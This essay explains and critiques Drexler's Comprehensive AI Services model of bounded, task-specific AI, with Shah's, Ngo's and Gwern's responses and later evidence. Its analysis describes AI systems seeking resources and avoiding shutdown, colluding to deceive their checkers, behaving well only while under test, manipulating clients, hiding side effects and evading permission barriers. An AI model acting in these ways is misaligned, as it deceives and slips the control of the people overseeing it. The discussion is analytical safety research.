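# Aligned Competition and Human Coordination as Premises of Comprehensive AI Services

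## What is the services model of advanced AI?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop. In this model, general intelligence is a property of a large and growing pool of AI systems, each of which performs particular tasks for someone. No single system needs to have all the abilities or to have long-term plans of its own. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He was a senior research fellow at the institute.

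Drexler first wrote the report as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people who study AI safety. By his own account, he made only a modest effort to harmonise the terminology when he joined them together, so the same idea appears under slightly different descriptions. The report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, so its examples are systems from the preceding years: machine translation, image recognition, self-driving cars, and programs that search for better neural-network designs.

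### The agent that Drexler argued against

The best-known account of the picture Drexler opposed is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but the idea is older. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines that outperform people at designing machines could design even better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often imagined this happening inside one system, which rewrites its own workings, gains abilities far beyond those of people, and uses them to pursue some goal in the world. An *AGI agent* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) is a single general AI system of this sort, which pursues open-ended goals in the world and may improve itself.

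The worry about such an agent does not depend on malice. Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals would lead an agent to the same intermediate goals: to keep itself running, keep its goals from changing, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources. He called this instrumental convergence. Drexler recalls that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made a similar point around 1990, observing that even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

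Drexler accepts this reasoning but argues that it applies only to agents whose goals concern the indefinite future. Bostrom also defended an "orthogonality thesis", according to which almost any final goal can go together with almost any degree of intelligence. Drexler points out that this includes combining very great intelligence with a small, short-term goal. If so, engineers could get superhuman work from systems that have no use for survival or resources. He also doubts that anyone needs AGI agents to get the benefits of advanced AI, though he thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it.

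### Services, clients and bounded tasks

A *service* is an AI system's performance of a task for a *client*, which may be a person, an organisation or, as is common in software engineering, another program. In a self-driving car, the component that recognises pedestrians serves the component that plans the car's movements, and the whole car serves its passenger. A service can therefore also be a client, and Drexler expects high-level services to work by employing and coordinating lower-level ones. An AI system that acts for no outside client provides no service, and he prefers to describe such a system in the older vocabulary of goals and utility functions (numerical scores that an agent assigns to outcomes and tries to maximise).

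A task is *bounded* when the service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service the same way. These bounds don't limit how difficult the task is or how well the system does it, so Shah counts superintelligent translation as a service. He also counts agents that learn by reinforcement (trial, error and reward) and act in separate episodes that end. The model therefore allows for agents. For example, a system that drives a car across town plans and acts in the world, but its task ends when the car arrives.

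### How a pool of services becomes general

In Drexler's model, building a new service is itself a task that a service can do, so the collection can grow to cover tasks that none of its existing services can do. He assumes that progress in AI will let people automate all human tasks incrementally. The parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks, so progress in AI will automate those too, and speed up AI research as it does so. This argument depends mostly on the initial assumption, which Drexler takes as a hypothesis and does not try to prove, though he could point to early examples of automated AI research. By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better network architectures and training algorithms, although people still had to define the space in which each program searched.

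When a client wants something new, a group of development services interprets the request, asks about whatever is unclear, proposes ways of doing the job, builds and tests a system, and then monitors it in use and upgrades it. The new system might come from fresh training, as Shah notes, or from a new combination of existing services. Better building blocks also go back into the development services, so the technology improves recursively, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but no system has to rewrite itself, because one stable system builds another. Development services also build one another, a regress Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

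Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, because when a task comes up that the pool of services cannot yet do, the pool can produce a service for it. He concludes that anyone who proposes that an AGI agent could offer something beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for instance as infeasible. That is fair as a point about definitions, but it does not establish that a pool of services would do the work as cheaply or as well as one integrated system. Shah expects that a single agent would outperform the services at most tasks once somebody can make one. Comprehensive coverage also creates dangers, since it includes the service of building an unaligned AGI agent for a client who asks for it.

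In *human-directed coordination*, people and their institutions choose the goals, assign tasks to AI services and combine the results, even if other services help them do so. *Emergent agency* is goal-directed behaviour by a group of systems that no designer intended, and it can arise even if no single system shows it alone. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agency among the questions that need further study.

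### A sentence and a bank balance

The clearest example of a bounded task is machine translation, which Drexler uses several times. A translation system takes in text in one language and produces text in another. In programming notation, it is a function of type string → string, where a string is a sequence of characters. To translate really well, the system would need to know not only grammar and idiom but also history, sport, human motives, and enough chemistry to translate chemistry textbooks. Drexler sets no upper limit on the knowledge that could be useful. But a superintelligent translator has the same goal as a poor one, which is to translate the text it is given, and more resources can't help with that once the translation is complete.

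Translation systems of the time gave this idea some support. Google had trained its neural translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A single version with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) handled twelve language pairs and came fairly close to the performance of the best single-pair systems. Researchers found that Google's multilingual systems gave sentences with the same meaning similar internal encodings, even across languages. Drexler takes this as a sign that the encodings represent meaning in a form largely independent of any particular language. The systems had acquired something like knowledge of indefinite scope while still performing only translation.

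The translator that people use can also be a fixed piece of software. Learning takes place in a separate development process, and the finished product need not learn from its work or remember earlier requests. Developers do not need to write a formal definition of translation, because the training examples, the scoring of outputs and the limits on computing power define the task implicitly. Drexler thinks the limits on computing power also matter for safety, because developers who optimise for both quality and efficiency will tend to remove any computation that does not serve translation. He leaves open how wide a range of tasks resembles translation in this respect.

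A system of similar ability could instead be given the job of increasing a bank balance indefinitely. Drexler describes a system driven by reinforcement learning that can read from and write to the internet, with the objective of maximising the net flow of money into certain accounts. It might take a short position, which is a bet that an asset's price will fall, and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The task has no target balance or end date, so more computing power, more influence and avoiding shutdown would all help the system earn more. Bostrom's intermediate goals therefore all reappear, although the system may know no more about the world than the translator does. Writing an investment plan by Friday would draw on much the same knowledge, but the task would be bounded.

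### Alignment with a task and alignment with human values

*Task alignment* means only that a system does the task its client intended, without harmful side effects. A good translator, for example, has to render the text as the client intended and do no damage along the way, which doesn't require a theory of the good life. Alignment with human values in general requires far more, because the system would have to act on some account of what is good for people in every situation it might meet.

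Drexler illustrates the difference with an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. Unless its goal rules such things out, the system might steal resources or kidnap people as test subjects, so it seems that one must define human welfare before one can safely give the order. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many different jobs, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money and treating patients. Regulators, physicians and patients already have a say in many of them. If these jobs are divided among different systems, each system needs to be aligned only with its own job.

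The clause about side effects brings back some human values, since a system can avoid harm only if its design reflects what people count as harm. Drexler proposes predictive models of human approval and disapproval, which developers would train on news, fiction, law and other records of how people react to what others do. He concedes that the classic problems of value alignment arise again for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, even if such models would make some of them milder. Task alignment also doesn't prevent misuse by the client, since a service that writes malicious software for a thief, exactly as the thief intended, has done its task.

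### Kinds of competition and kinds of multipolar world

*Competition within a system* is rivalry that a designer sets up among AI components to improve and check results. For example, two services might propose different designs for a bridge, while a critic is scored on the faults it finds in both. Drexler mentions a familiar example from security testing, in which red teams attack a system and blue teams defend it. The competing components all work for one client, who benefits from the rivalry and can rearrange or end it.

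*Competition between owners* is rivalry among the firms, states or individuals who use AI services. Nobody designed this contest, and usually nobody can stop it. Drexler's examples include missile defence and high-frequency trading, where a side that doesn't let machines make the quick decisions may lose. Another is the drive to win market share with news that spreads whether or not it is true. Critics inside a firm may catch a faulty bridge design, but they don't stop a rival firm from offering a cheaper bridge. In *aligned competition*, each AI system serves its own client faithfully, and the systems compete because their clients do.

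A world is *multipolar* if it has many powerful AI systems or owners and no single one dominates. Such worlds differ greatly depending on whether the systems serve their clients and, if they do not, whether the systems act together.

The AIs might be misaligned and coordinate with each other. Drexler found that people informally discussing AI safety often assumed that any set of highly capable rational agents would in effect act as one. In the worst case he considers, each system infers from very little information that others like it exist, and all of them deceive people in pursuit of shared objectives. This is *collusion*, in which AI systems that ought to be independent or opposed act together against their clients' interests. Having many systems is then hardly better for people than having one, because the system meant to check an answer takes part in the deception.

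Misaligned AIs might also fail to coordinate, or have no reason to. Each has aims that its client did not intend, but those aims differ, so what helps one system may hurt another. A system that gains by exposing errors will expose another system's false answer even if neither aims to be honest. People could make use of this rivalry, but they could also be harmed by it, as bystanders are in a war.

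In a world of aligned AIs whose owners compete, every system does what its client intends. For example, two hostile states might have missile defences that follow orders exactly, and two trading firms might have programs that make money for the right firm. Wars, arms races and ruinous price-cutting were already possible among the owners, and they remain possible because more reliable machines do not give the owners a common interest. An actual world could also be mixed, with one state's systems doing what it intends while a rival's do not.

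## What does the model assume about alignment, competition and human control?

Drexler heads his introduction with the claim that responsible development of AI services can deliver the value of general-purpose AI without the risks of self-modifying agents. His case for this rests on five premises, which he never lists together but spreads across about forty sections that he wrote for different discussions.

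| No. | Premise | Main passages in Drexler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practical work divides into bounded tasks, and so does the work of managing those tasks | Sections 8.4 and 19.6 |
| 2 | Development and testing can produce systems that each do their task as intended | Sections I.6, 12.7, 23 and 28.5 |
| 3 | Diverse systems with competing roles can check one another | Sections 4.4, 12.8, 20 and 33.5 |
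| 4 | People set the goals and keep the strategic decisions | Sections 24.4, 26.7 and 27.7 |
| 5 | Incentives do not strongly favour abandoning this pattern for AGI agents | Sections II.5.1, 11.4 and 12.3 |

### What each premise contributes

If the translator were bounded but its manager were not, the danger would only move to the manager. Drexler therefore argues that management is bounded too, because each of its tasks, from consulting users to upgrading a finished system, has an end. He also argues that more powerful optimisation can make bounded systems in general safer, as it can with translators, provided that developers aim to reduce unintended effects on people as well as the use of computing resources. He compares such systems to vehicles built for different purposes, such as a racing car that can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus that can't reach record speeds.

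Unless tasks are bounded, Drexler can't conclude that a very capable system has no use for survival, influence or extra resources. That conclusion could fail for one kind of work and still hold for the rest. He writes that practical tasks "are (or can be)" bounded, and his claim depends largely on the "can be", because a client who could ask for an investment plan by Friday may still prefer a fund manager that never stops.

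The premise about testing relies on finished services staying fixed, so that people use what developers tested. Drexler also expects that developers can examine one component at a time. They could test a model of human preferences, for example, without the doubts that arise when the same ability is part of an agent with its own goals and perhaps a reason to deceive. This reasoning depends on the premise that systems are bounded, since a good test result means little if a system behaves well only because it is under test. If development and testing can't do what he hopes, people will have bounded systems that do the wrong thing. He would also have to give up his conclusion about biomedical research, that unsafe development is best viewed as a "bad-actor risk", because he makes it conditional on safety being fairly cheap. If careful developers can't get systems to do as intended at a reasonable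 cost, they will have accidents too.

Competition among AI systems extends a familiar engineering practice. Engineers compare independent proposals, send designs out for review and pay people to attack them, and Drexler claims that all of these methods still work when the proposers and reviewers are superintelligent. If he is wrong, people can rely on answers they can't check only when each system is reliable by itself, which testing alone would have to establish. If testing were perfect, nobody would need the critics. Testing and competition can therefore each make up for some weakness in the other. They could also fail together, since a system that can fool its testers may be able to fool its critics or collude with them.

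Drexler distinguishes between people taking part in research and people guiding and monitoring it. Taking part may slow the work down, but people can set objectives, judge results and watch for trouble from outside. He therefore thinks they could leave the day-to-day work of basic AI research to machines and still direct it. When services design something for the world at large, he regards oversight as part of the product, because the aim is to give people what they want. He also expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, since a system that can decide well can also offer them good options. If people give up this role, every system may still do its bounded task, but nobody will have chosen the combined result.

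The premise about incentives concerns what people want from AI, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or disarming an opponent. Drexler argues that neither military nor economic competition in itself requires an agent with open-ended goals to do these things. He also argues that anyone able to build a self-improving agent could use the same technology to automate ordinary development, without making the process opaque. If this premise is wrong, the design may go unused even if it is as safe as he says.

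Drexler hedges this premise more than the others because he thinks scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition will encourage people to build AGI agents anyway. He answers that powerful services can come first and that people can use them to prepare. In section 32 he imagines rival teams of AI systems that search for possible attacks and design defences, followed by security services with far greater resources than any attacker. This requires a head start, which he expects because he thinks AGI agents, unlike services, need conceptual breakthroughs. But the head start might be short if somebody could make an adequate agent by connecting a service that writes plans to one that carries them out.

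### Does the model take aligned systems for granted?

Some readers think the model assumes that AI systems are aligned and is only about what people will do with them. Drexler gives them some reason to think so when he writes in his preface that problems about what AI systems might choose to do look "relatively tractable", and that his work draws attention to what people might choose to do. He also wrote most of his table of contents as declarative sentences so that it would serve as an overview. Anyone who reads only the headings sees the claims that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" and that collusion "can readily be avoided", without the qualifications that follow.

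The clearest evidence against this reading is in Section 13.4, where Drexler replies to the intuition that one general agent would be simpler than a whole economy of services. He thinks the agent looks simple only because people skip over the difficult parts. Those who describe a self-improving agent typically assume some unexplained breakthrough in machine learning, and a defender of services could assume the same breakthrough. Likewise, a simplified services model "could arbitrarily assume aligned systems with bounded goals and action spaces". Drexler mentions this as a shortcut, and contrasts it with a deeper model of how developers would produce such systems and how they might fail, for instance by inadvertently giving rise to agents with problematic goals. He concludes that many of the old problems of AGI safety remain, in a setting that is "perhaps more tractable".

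In section 20, Drexler goes further and treats the components as possible deceivers. He wants to get trustworthy answers from superintelligent question-answering systems, which he calls oracles, even when no single one can be trusted. He assumes that developers can build systems competent enough to answer and can control what information each one receives, but he doesn't assume that the systems have good intentions. He argues that differences in what the systems know and do would make a conspiracy among them fragile.

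Drexler starts from an even worse position in section 30, where developers are about to build opaque, self-improving systems whose goals nobody understands. He suggests that they return to earlier, harmless versions and repeat the development with variations. They would then set the resulting systems to compete at producing the most compact "learning kernel", a small program that can be expanded into systems for tasks such as translation, vision and theorem proving. Since every unnecessary bit counts against a competitor, the winning kernels should contain no knowledge of history, geography or human affairs, which a harmful plan would require. Developers would then build on the kernels instead of using the suspect systems. This is an untested thought experiment, and it would fail if the competitors colluded, but it doesn't assume that they are aligned.

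In section 12.10, Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, so he doesn't treat the word "service" as a guarantee of safety. He describes AGI as a possible branch from the path of services, and a developer could take that branch gradually. Suppose a system orders stock for a warehouse one day at a time. Its owner later lets it plan for a season, and eventually tells it to run the warehouse until further notice and hire whatever other services it needs. No single change turns the service into an agent, but by the end the system has uses for money, influence and continued operation that it didn't have at the beginning. Drexler concludes that developers need to understand the preconditions for risk much better to stay on safe paths. He thinks this knowledge would also let them use a wider range of designs at the same level of safety.

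Drexler gives reasons to think that developers could achieve alignment for bounded tasks, rather than simply assuming it, but he doesn't demonstrate it. He also offers a second line of defence in case they fail. Both alignment and this second defence depend on developers who are competent and careful enough to set the bounds, control the information and keep the critics independent.

### Where the model sits among multipolar worlds

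The three multipolar cases differ in whether the AI systems serve their clients and, if they don't, whether the systems act together. Drexler discusses all three at different points.

In section 20, Drexler discusses misaligned systems that coordinate, mainly to rule them out. He is willing to use misaligned systems that do not coordinate. Each system in his composite oracle might have a reason to lie, but it cannot rely on the others to support the lie.

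Section 32 describes uncoordinated misalignment on a much larger scale. Drexler imagines people coexisting with superintelligent agents that do not share their values, while AI security services hold those agents in check. He points out that this does not presuppose that AGI alignment has been solved. But the security services must perform their own task faithfully, so this world contains both aligned and misaligned systems.

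In section 25, Drexler considers AI advisers built by competing developers. An adviser rewarded for results in the world has a motive to manipulate its client, because advice that the client ignores produces no results. Drexler proposes rewarding the adviser instead for E[U | a], the expected value of the outcome U given that the client takes the advised action a. This does not depend on P(a), the probability that the client takes the action, so the adviser gains nothing by pressuring the client to take it. But developers compete for users, and users may prefer flattering or exciting advice to good advice. Drexler expects competition to favour manipulative systems unless something counteracts this pressure. Such a system does what its developer intended while harming the person it advises, so whether it counts as aligned depends on which of them it is meant to serve.

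Other passages concern only how many systems or owners there are. In section 33 Drexler expects any AI system to exist among peers whose combined abilities exceed its own. In section 34 he allows that one organisation might pull far ahead if progress accelerates steeply and depends on tools that the organisation keeps to itself. There would then be many systems but a single dominant owner. The proposers and critics could still check one another, because they don't need to belong to different firms. The safety argument therefore depends on competition within a system, and competition between owners is mostly a source of pressure and danger.

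The model does not match any of the three cases exactly. Those cases differ in facts that a developer may be unable to find out, such as whether a system is faithful and whether it would conspire. Drexler's design is for developers who don't know these facts. If the proposers and critics are all faithful, the checks take some extra effort. If they are unfaithful but working against each other, the checks can still expose a bad answer. The design fails if they are unfaithful and collude, so it depends heavily on his argument that collusion is avoidable. "Trustworthiness can be an emergent property", he writes, meaning that a client could trust the whole arrangement without trusting each system in it. The design gives no comparable protection when the systems are faithful but their owners are hostile to each other, since each owner can use a well-checked set of services against the other.

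### A forecast and a recommendation

In section 4, Drexler says the model both describes how AI will develop and prescribes how people should develop it. The description starts from the separate, task-specific systems that developers were already building. He expects that this way of working can continue, without any break in the technology, until services cover nearly every task at a superintelligent level. He also recommends that developers keep to this pattern deliberately, because it leaves room for competing and adversarial roles and lets them avoid the classic dangers of a self-modifying agent.

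He calls it fortunate that the description and the prescription agree, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what they already do. He later proposes interim guidelines on this basis. These would first record existing good practice, such as modular design and testing before release, and would place little burden on researchers.

Whether the model is read as a forecast or a recommendation affects what counts as evidence against it. Drexler often writes that services "will (or readily could)" precede superintelligent agents. "Will" is a forecast, whereas "readily could" means only that people have the option. If most developers gave up specialised products and built general agents that worked for long periods on open-ended goals, the forecast would be wrong but the recommendation could still be right. Advice can be sound even when most people ignore it. Refuting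 the recommendation would require showing that bounded, mutually checked systems are themselves dangerous or cannot do the work people need. Drexler partly concedes the danger, writing that keeping to the model "by no means guarantees" good outcomes, even when people use it with good intentions.

Developers abandoning the pattern could also weaken Drexler's recommendation, because he says that the pattern can foster safety without slowing AI development or making it less efficient. If they abandoned it because agents did the work better or more cheaply, anyone who followed his advice would give up those advantages and might lose ground to rivals who ignored it. If they abandoned it out of curiosity or ambition, following the advice would still involve no such sacrifice. The reasons for leaving therefore matter more than the number of developers who leave. A few departures would not disprove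 the forecast, which already allows for some.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can check whether tasks stay bounded, whether testing works and whether critics catch deception, regardless of what the industry chooses to build. The premises about human control and incentives are partly predictions about what people will choose, so the conduct of firms and governments is direct evidence for or against them.

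### How two early readers stated the premises

Two summaries of the model appeared in January 2019, Shah's and one by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. Ngo wrote his before reading Shah's. He had discussed the model with Drexler several times, and he revised his summary in response to Drexler's comments.

Ngo's version centres on the absence of any system that optimises extremely hard for its own goals. One reason he expects this is that a group whose members compete with or criticise one another differs in structure from a single rational agent. Drexler's section on oracles uses competition to catch deceptive answers, but Ngo doesn't present it that way. He says safety researchers should work on how to specify bounded tasks and on which combinations of systems, tasks and selection pressures lead to risky behaviour. He doesn't list as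 a premise that each service will do what its client intended. This supports the view that the model leaves alignment as work to be done.

On human control, Ngo writes that services will improve AI technology "usually with humans in the loop". Drexler differs slightly in that he would let people leave the inner loop of basic research as long as they continue to guide and monitor it.

Ngo and Shah both doubt the premise about incentives. As Ngo describes it, there will be little demand for unified AI because groups of services will do large tasks "just as well or better". Shah expects a single agent to do most tasks better. Ngo objects that powerful services are hard to make safe and that weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with an agent.

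Ngo nevertheless thinks that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent with unbounded goals. He can therefore accept much of the reasoning behind the recommendation even though he rejects the forecast for anything beyond the early stages of AI. He finds the model most valuable as a research agenda on systems made from modular, bounded parts.

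The two summaries also treat boundedness differently. Shah makes it part of the definition of a service, so a system that outgrows its bounds is no longer a service, and the uncertainty is about whether people will keep using services. Ngo instead predicts that each service will be relatively specialised and "myopic", meaning focused on its performance in the current episode rather than on the whole future. That prediction could be wrong, because the systems that companies sell as services might become less bounded as their tasks grow longer and more varied.

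## Do AI services stay bounded and task-focused?

Drexler has three arguments for expecting services to stay within their tasks: one about goals, one about optimisation and one about what customers want. He wrote them when most AI systems did one kind of work. Companies now adapt a few general models to many kinds of work, which has weakened the argument about optimisation most.

### Great intelligence with a small goal

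If the orthogonality thesis is right that great intelligence can serve a small, short-term goal, a very capable service need not have any use for survival or resources. Drexler adds that many intelligent systems, such as programs that prove theorems or work through a series of design improvements, are not agents situated in a world. He also finds it difficult to name a human goal, other than explicitly optimising the world, for which anything would work better than systems with bounded goals.

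This reasoning holds for a system whose goal really is the task. The orthogonality thesis implies only that such a system could exist. Drexler's argument also requires that training a system on a bounded task produces one that aims at nothing further. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and systems with different aims can behave alike while developers are scoring them. For example, a translation system that aimed to stay in use for as long as possible would also translate well.

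Shah thought Drexler had not dealt with this problem. Drexler separates learning, which happens during development, from the finished product's work, but a finished system with access to a memory can still make plans and look things up. As Shah pointed out, such a system could wait until after training to plan how to seize power, and read about whatever subjects the plan required. It would not need to practise during training, where developers might notice.

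Limits on a planner's task do not necessarily limit the plan it produces. A service that has one hour to write a plan for curing cancer has no use for money once the hour is over. Its plan might still include acquiring a great deal of money and hiding information from regulators, because those steps would help whoever carried it out. A person who reads the plan can reject it, but somebody in a hurry might connect the planner directly to a service that carries out plans.

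### Optimisation as a constraint

Many writers on AI safety treat powerful optimisation as a danger in itself, whereas Drexler expects it to make bounded systems safer. One can write his idea as a score that developers try to maximise:

V − λC − μE

Here V is the value of the results, C is the amount of computing the system uses, and E measures its unintended effects on people. The weights λ and μ set how heavily C and E count against V. If a translation system used some of its computing to plan a robbery, C would rise and V would not. A developer who optimised harder would therefore be more likely to get a system that didn't do this planning.

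Developers can give computing a weight above its market price to remove anything the task doesn't need. Drexler writes that optimised components will have no spare time to think about world domination. Developers don't have to list the dangers in advance, because even a harmful plan that nobody has imagined takes computing to work out, and it may require information that an efficient system has left out.

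He draws a strong conclusion about abilities as well as behaviour. An efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path", and an efficient route planner will never translate. This follows only if each off-task ability uses resources of its own, so that removing it saves something, as removing a seat from a bus saves weight. But if a neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, removing its knowledge of roads might save nothing and might even make it worse at translating travel guides.

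The term for unintended effects can only penalise effects that developers detect, so heavy optimisation could favour a system that hides its effects over one that avoids them. Drexler's proposed models of human approval might help developers detect such effects, but the resulting system's safety would then depend on how good those models were.

### What an AGI agent would add

According to Drexler, people who think AGI agents are more or less unavoidable give two reasons. AI that improves AI might become such an agent almost regardless of what its developers do, or such an agent might be so valuable that somebody would be sure to build it. He answers both by pointing to the service of developing new services, which improves the technology and adds abilities on request. Nothing customers want, whether a driver, a proof or a symphony, requires every ability an AI system could have. An AGI agent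 would do the same development work inside one opaque system, and Drexler sees no benefit to the customer in that.

Drexler's conclusion holds only if dividing the work among services doesn't make it much slower or worse. Shah doubted this because, in image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end, with every part adjusted at once towards the final result, overtook systems assembled from separately designed stages. Drexler replied that an integrated system must contain the same mechanisms for combining skills, only hidden from view. He also argued that most skills, such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, have few direct connections to one another. Shah suspected that those connections look sparse because human minds are too limited to use more of them.

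Shah later clarified that, for any task, he thinks there is some amount of data, computing and model size beyond which an integrated system does better than an assembled one, and that this amount rises with the task's difficulty. At any time, people would then use assembled systems for the hardest tasks, while integrated systems took over tasks that used to be the hardest. If he is right, groups of services could keep doing the most advanced work for many years, even though an integrated system would eventually replace each group. Drexler's claim that one agent offers no compelling value would then hold for the hardest tasks but not for most others.

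### Why acting can make a system more capable

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against a related proposal, the "tool AI", which only computes answers, such as a driving route, and leaves people to act on them. An "agent AI" acts for itself. Gwern lists Drexler's report in the further reading as an opposing argument.

Gwern's economic argument is that people want results more than advice. Directions, for example, are a substitute for being at the destination. Waiting for a person's approval can also cancel out most of the benefit of a faster machine. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make each decision, removing every other delay can only double its speed. In chess, people once improved on their programs by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by the human partners'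 mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The more original argument, about intelligence, is that a system can use choices to learn and think better, even when its only product is an answer. It can choose which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a difficult case, or which example to ask about next. Gwern cites a toy problem in which choosing the examples reduces the number a learner needs, for an error of ε, from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Suppose the answer changes from "no" to "yes" somewhere along a line, and the learner must find that point to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs roughly a thousand randomly chosen examples, but only about ten if it always asks about the middle of the stretch that remains uncertain.

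Acting in an environment helps in a similar way. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that did not occur in the human games. Similarly, a robot arm can learn to grip objects by trying its best guess and improving on it. It would learn almost nothing from a data set of random movements, because they almost never end in a successful grip.

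Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can work as a tool by choosing to do nothing but communicate, so it can match any tool and beat it where acting helps. Gwern says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. Gwern also grants that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing to train.

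Most of this is compatible with Drexler's model, which allows services to act. AlphaGo chooses its moves, but its task ends with the game. A medical system that decides which part of a scan to look at again is still only reading one scan. Gwern gives good reasons to expect systems that choose and act, but not yet to expect systems with open-ended goals. The proof also concerns the best performance an agent could reach. It doesn't show that an agent with more freedom will hold back when its client would want it to.

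Gwern's argument gives more reason to doubt that services will stay bounded over time. If each additional freedom slightly improves the results, clients have a reason to grant it, and they may remove the limits one by one. One of Gwern's examples of what people want is a "money pump spitting cash at us", a job with no natural end, although how many owners would ask for one depends on the competition among them. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

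### One general model in many roles

A foundation model, such as the language model GPT-4, is a large model that a company trains once on very broad data and then adapts to particular uses. In 2018, training budgets were small enough for developers to build a separate model for each task. But suppose adequate performance requires a $100 million training run. Fifty separate models would then cost $5 billion. If one general model also costs $100 million and each adaptation costs $1 million, all fifty uses would cost $150 million together.

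A translation service that runs on a general language model can also write software and plan a journey, so the client no longer has a translator that can only translate. This is a serious objection to the picture of specialised components that runs through much of Drexler's report. Few firms can afford to train foundation models, so many services are built on the same one, and a flaw in it may turn up in all of them. Large models cost more to run, so a company that only needs translation may still prefer a smaller model that does little else. But the general model already exists by then, and the company may decide that the saving isn't worth the trouble.

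Drexler returned to his model in 2023 and conceded that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but he argued that a general AI model can still fill a narrow role. Developers fit it to the role with further training and instructions, and he thought its breadth made this easier. He described the resulting task focus as flawed but bounded. He also accepted that language models significantly weaken, but do not refute, his argument that a single system with broad abilities would be too complex to be attractive. He acknowledged that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and expected people to build them, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were worth more than a group of systems with focused roles.

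Drexler's reply supports his recommendation better than it supports his argument about optimisation. A language model in a narrow role can still do many other things, whereas he had argued that removing off-task computation would leave a system that could do little else. He noted that such a model may pursue a modest goal or propose plans for conquering the world, depending on the prompt. Gwern similarly observes that GPT-3 could imitate agents well, although it learned only to predict text. The cost of computing still matters each time the model is used, because a client who pays for every minute has a reason to stop a system that strays from its task, provided the client notices.

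### Capability, assignment and permissions

"Bounded" can describe a model's capability (what it is able to do), its assignment (what a client asks of it in one run), or its permissions (what it may access or change during that run). Drexler's example of an AI translator had narrow limits on all three, so he had less need to distinguish them.

A company asks a coding assistant that runs on a general model to fix an error in how a payroll program handles leap years. The model could also translate a novel, design an advertising campaign or write software that steals passwords, so its capability has no useful limit. The assignment is narrow because it ends when the program calculates the dates correctly and passes its tests, or after two hours. The assistant's permissions are also narrow, since it may read and change a copy of the program's code but has no access to the internet, the employees'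 records or the version of the program that pays people.

If the company told the assistant to keep improving the code until further notice, the assistant would have a reason to keep running, even though it could still change only the copy. The company could instead keep the original assignment but give the assistant an administrator's password. The job would still end within two hours, but a mistake could now stop everyone's wages.

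Drexler's argument about goals is about the tasks that systems are given. It still applies to general models as long as clients ask for things that end and the system pursues what they asked for. His argument about optimisation was mostly about capability. If systems are no longer narrow in what they can do, then permissions have to provide much of the restraint that he expected to come from missing abilities.

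The company can restrict the assistant's permissions by telling it not to open the employees' records, or by running it on a machine that has no connection to them. The second method is stronger because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but it can still fail if the engineers have left a gap or the model finds a way around the barrier.

### How difficult the tasks have become

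The time a human expert needs for a task is a rough measure of its difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

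A model has an even chance of success on average across tasks as long as its horizon, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in March 2026 and added the result to its chart in May. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires both successes and failures on tasks of about that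 length. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are few failures to use, and small changes in the data can change the estimate a lot.

METR published a new assessment in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relies on a report in The Information to say that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The figure is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend of doubling about every four months.

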